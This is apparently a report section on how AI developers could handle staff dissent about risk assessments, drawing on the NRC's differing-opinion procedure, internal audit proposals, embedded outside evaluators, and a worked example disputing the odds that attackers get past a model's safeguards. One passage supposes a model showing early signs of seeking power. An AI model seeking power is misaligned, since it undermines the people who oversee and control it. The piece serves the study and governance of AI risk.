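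Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers in the same edition thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. This finding matters more to a dissenter, because persuading a company that a model has crossed a danger threshold achieves less if the company no longer promises to stop when that happens.

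## Proposals for a differing-opinion procedure at AI developers

David Robinson wanted AI developers to run like nuclear plants, and one practice they could copy is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional opinions. OpenAI and Anthropic already let staff escalate objections, but neither promises an independent panel or an appeal. Researchers have proposed ways to add these, and both companies have begun to admit outside evaluators who could hear dissent directly from staff.

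### A panel modelled on the NRC's

Hastings-Woodhouse designed a dissent channel for an imagined US government project to build AI that matches people at every cognitive task. Like the NRC's procedure, it would have a three-person panel, surrogates and appeals. It would be open to contractors. The project's internal auditors would be well suited to serve on the panel because their job would already be to look for flaws in how the project manages risk.

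The proposal puts stronger checks around the dissent channel than the NRC does. A separate team that only estimates risk would report the probability of each kind of catastrophe before the project moved to a new stage, such as using a model internally. A board of technical experts would then have to approve the move by a supermajority. A dissenter who persuaded enough of the board could therefore block the move, whereas an NRC panel can only advise the head of an office.

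Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cable that any worker can pull to stop a Toyota production line. Because someone could use the power for sabotage, the paper also offers a milder version, in which staff request a pause and the audit and risk teams quickly decide whether to grant it.

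Much of this depends on Congress giving the board its authority. A private company would have to bind itself, and could later reverse that commitment.

### An audit team that reports to the board

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that companies set up an internal audit team, which they could do without a new law. The team would check whether the company's risk management works and report to the board instead of to management. Directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them. A chief risk officer would tell the board how large the risk is. The head of internal audit would tell it how far to trust that estimate, which is almost the same question a dissenter raises by disputing it.

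Schuett also wants the team to take concerns from staff. In his example, an engineer sees early signs that a model seeks power, but the research lead wants to release the model and threatens to dismiss the engineer for speaking up. The auditors could take the case to the board without sensitive information leaving the company. They could also attend discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations, since the people who test a model have often helped to build it.

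Schuett admits that internal auditors don't typically hear such concerns, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Managers may find informal ways to influence the team, and its work could delay releases by weeks or months. The proposal also doesn't include a panel or a written reply to the employee. An audit team would therefore be a good office to run a dissent procedure, but not a substitute for one.

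### How far the companies have let evaluators in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Sam Altman responded for OpenAI that "we will do the same" (Prothom Alo, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*).

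Anthropic carried out a good part of its commitment within five weeks. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems by 15 October. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less access. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish.

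OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's terms, which UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes, are noticeably tighter than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams | Agreed questions, models and periods |
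| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects the staff; Apollo can suggest names |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

The rules on contact with staff matter most for dissent. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic wants its staff to treat the METR team like colleagues who work on alignment risks. An Anthropic researcher who disputes a finding should therefore be able to explain their reasons to someone outside the company.

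At OpenAI, a dissenter whom the company has not selected has no obvious route to Apollo. Even after an interview, Apollo must send any follow-up on confidential matters through the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. This condition could work for a fact, such as how long a test ran, but is poorly suited to an employee's judgment that the test was too short.

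Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge, and the terms support his view. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself says METR's work there will be less expansive than METR had proposed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls this a first phase and expects longer engagements. Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which could be particularly useful.

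Embedded teams are also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had a similar problem. They spent six days on site, and Mother Jones reports that they handed much of the reading to AI agents whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's.

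Employees who know where an analysis is weak could save evaluators a lot of searching. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. But a right to hear employees doesn't oblige evaluators to answer them, and a team of six may reasonably decide to investigate something else.

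### A tenfold disagreement

Suppose a developer's risk report puts the chance that its new model will contribute to a catastrophic cyberattack this year at 0.1%. A safety researcher thinks it is 1%. Each figure is the product of three estimates:

| | Published | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries to use the model for such an attack | 20% | 20% |
| The model could give the group decisive help | 10% | 10% |
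| The group gets past the safeguards | 5% | 50% |
| **All three** | **0.1%** | **1%** |

The researcher objects that the company's testers attacked the safeguards for only two days, while a capable group would keep trying for months. Nobody broke a rule, because the company's safety framework sets no minimum length for the test.

Under an NRC-style procedure, the researcher would file a statement disputing the 5% estimate, and the company would appoint a three-person panel. A senior internal auditor could chair it, joined by an outside evaluator and a security specialist from a list the researcher supplies. The company would exclude the report's authors, the researcher's managers and anyone responsible for the launch from the panel.

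The panel would need the test plan, the record of every attempt to get past the safeguards, and staff comments on the draft report. It should also be able to interview the testers in private. If the outside member could not see customer data, the other two might have to summarise any evidence of attempted misuse.

An AI company's panel would have an advantage over the NRC's because it could repeat the experiment. Testers can attack a model's safeguards for another two weeks, whereas nobody could break a steam pipe at a working reactor to see whether the tubes held. Both sides should write down the result they expect before the test, so that neither can easily explain away the outcome.

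Suppose 20 testers try separately and 6 succeed. Their success rate is 30%, which would make the overall risk 0.6%. With so few testers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%, and the overall risk from 0.24% to 1.1%. If the longer test fairly imitates real attackers, the published figure is too low, and the researcher's figure is near the top of the plausible range.

If an AI developer copied the NRC's procedure exactly, the executive who approved the risk report would decide the outcome of a researcher's dissent from it. A company would do better to give the decision, or at least the appeal, to a board committee. Either way, the researcher should receive written reasons.

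The company would publish an addition to the risk report giving both original figures, the disputed assumption, the panel's finding and the decision. The addition would leave out how the testers got through, and would name the researcher only if the researcher wanted that. The company should also publish a yearly count of dissents and of the findings they changed.

### Speed

Under the NRC's 2023 time goals, a researcher who filed a differing opinion would wait 135 business days, or 27 weeks, for a decision. Anthropic's releases of Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were 60 days apart. At that rate, the company would release three newer models before it ruled on an opinion about the first.

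The NRC's timetable can be shortened, however, and the agency now aims for 11 to 21 business days. A company could allow 20 business days: two for screening, three to form the panel, ten for the new test, three for the report and two for the decision.

Four weeks is still too long to wait for an answer if the model comes out within days. The company could let staff object to the draft report, as NRC staff can, and limit access to the model while a serious objection is open. Some objections would then delay a release unnecessarily, so longer delays should require more senior approval, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's rule for pauses. An answer after the release would still have some value, because the next model may well go through the same two-day test.

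### Independence

Staff at AI developers often hold equity in their employer, so panel members could lose money if they upheld a dissent and the company delayed a release. They could also lose money if the model caused a disaster, but that loss is uncertain and further away.

An outside panel member partly solves this. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators bar them from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Two insiders could still outvote one outsider, so the outsider should be free to publish a minority opinion.

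Deciding who picks the outsider is harder. As experts pointed out to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree with the developer. A developer could set fixed terms, temporarily bar evaluators from later work, as at Millstone, and have someone other than management appoint them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could make the appointments.

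### Secrecy

A full account of the researcher's case could show attackers how to get past the safeguards and competitors how the company built them. The same information can be both a trade secret and essential evidence about risk, which is why, as Reuters reports, evaluators and developers have argued over redactions. Both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

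A reviewer can disagree in public without revealing much confidential information. METR read non-public material before publishing its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In METR's view, Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Readers learned that informed outsiders were unconvinced, which is the most important thing a dissent panel would need to tell them.

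Readers would have to take some of the dissent panel's reasoning on trust. Anthropic lets METR publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text, and the panel should have the same right.

### Evidence

Hopenfeld's reviewers could draw on ten tube ruptures and laboratory tests of cracked tubes. AI developers have much less evidence. Schuett points out that many AI risks are unprecedented, so companies often have to rely on forecasts.

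In the example, the panel could test the 5% figure because it concerned something testers can do. It could not have tested the 20% figure, because nobody has a long record of how often capable groups attempt such attacks with such models. If the researcher had disputed that figure, the panel would mostly have been comparing opinions.

The panel could still decide whether the company had good grounds for its figure, as METR did. If the grounds were poor, the company could publish a range and base its decision on the cautious end until it had better grounds. The panel would have to reject dissenting figures offered without a serious argument, or anyone could raise the official risk by naming a large number.

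Hastings-Woodhouse expects estimates of the risk from the next stage of development to be more accurate than long-range ones. A company that recorded its staff's short-term predictions about test results could learn over time whose judgment was better, though skill at predicting tests may not carry over to predicting catastrophes. Scarce evidence is a harder problem than speed, independence or secrecy because a company can't fix it by redesigning the procedure.

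### Whether a channel only absorbs dissent

Even a well-designed panel could make things worse if it gave unhappy employees a place to raise concerns but changed nothing. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a precedent from the Manhattan Project. In 1945, a committee advising the US government on nuclear energy and the use of the bomb had a panel of four physicists. The government set up the panel partly to appease scientists who worried about using the bomb first and about an arms race with the Soviet Union. The physicists weren't full members of the committee, and their advice wasn't binding. Many scientists disagreed with the panel's consensus on using the bomb against Japan, and some appealed separately in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition.

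An AI company could use a dissent panel the same way. It could assure regulators that independent reviewers had considered every objection, while an employee who might otherwise have gone to the authorities waited for a reply. The NRC's record only partly eases this worry, since the clearest evidence of changed regulatory decisions comes from 2 of 47 case files.

Without such a procedure, though, most dissenters make an argument that nobody has to answer and that leaves no record. A panel is more likely to change decisions if the company keeps outside routes open throughout the review, publishes how often dissents succeed, and gives the panel's findings some force. Hastings-Woodhouse would do the last of these through a board with binding powers. A company unwilling to go that far could adopt a narrower rule that nobody may use a risk figure to justify a release once a panel finds that the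 evidence doesn't support it. The company in the example could still release its model, but it would have to defend releasing it at a risk of 0.6%.
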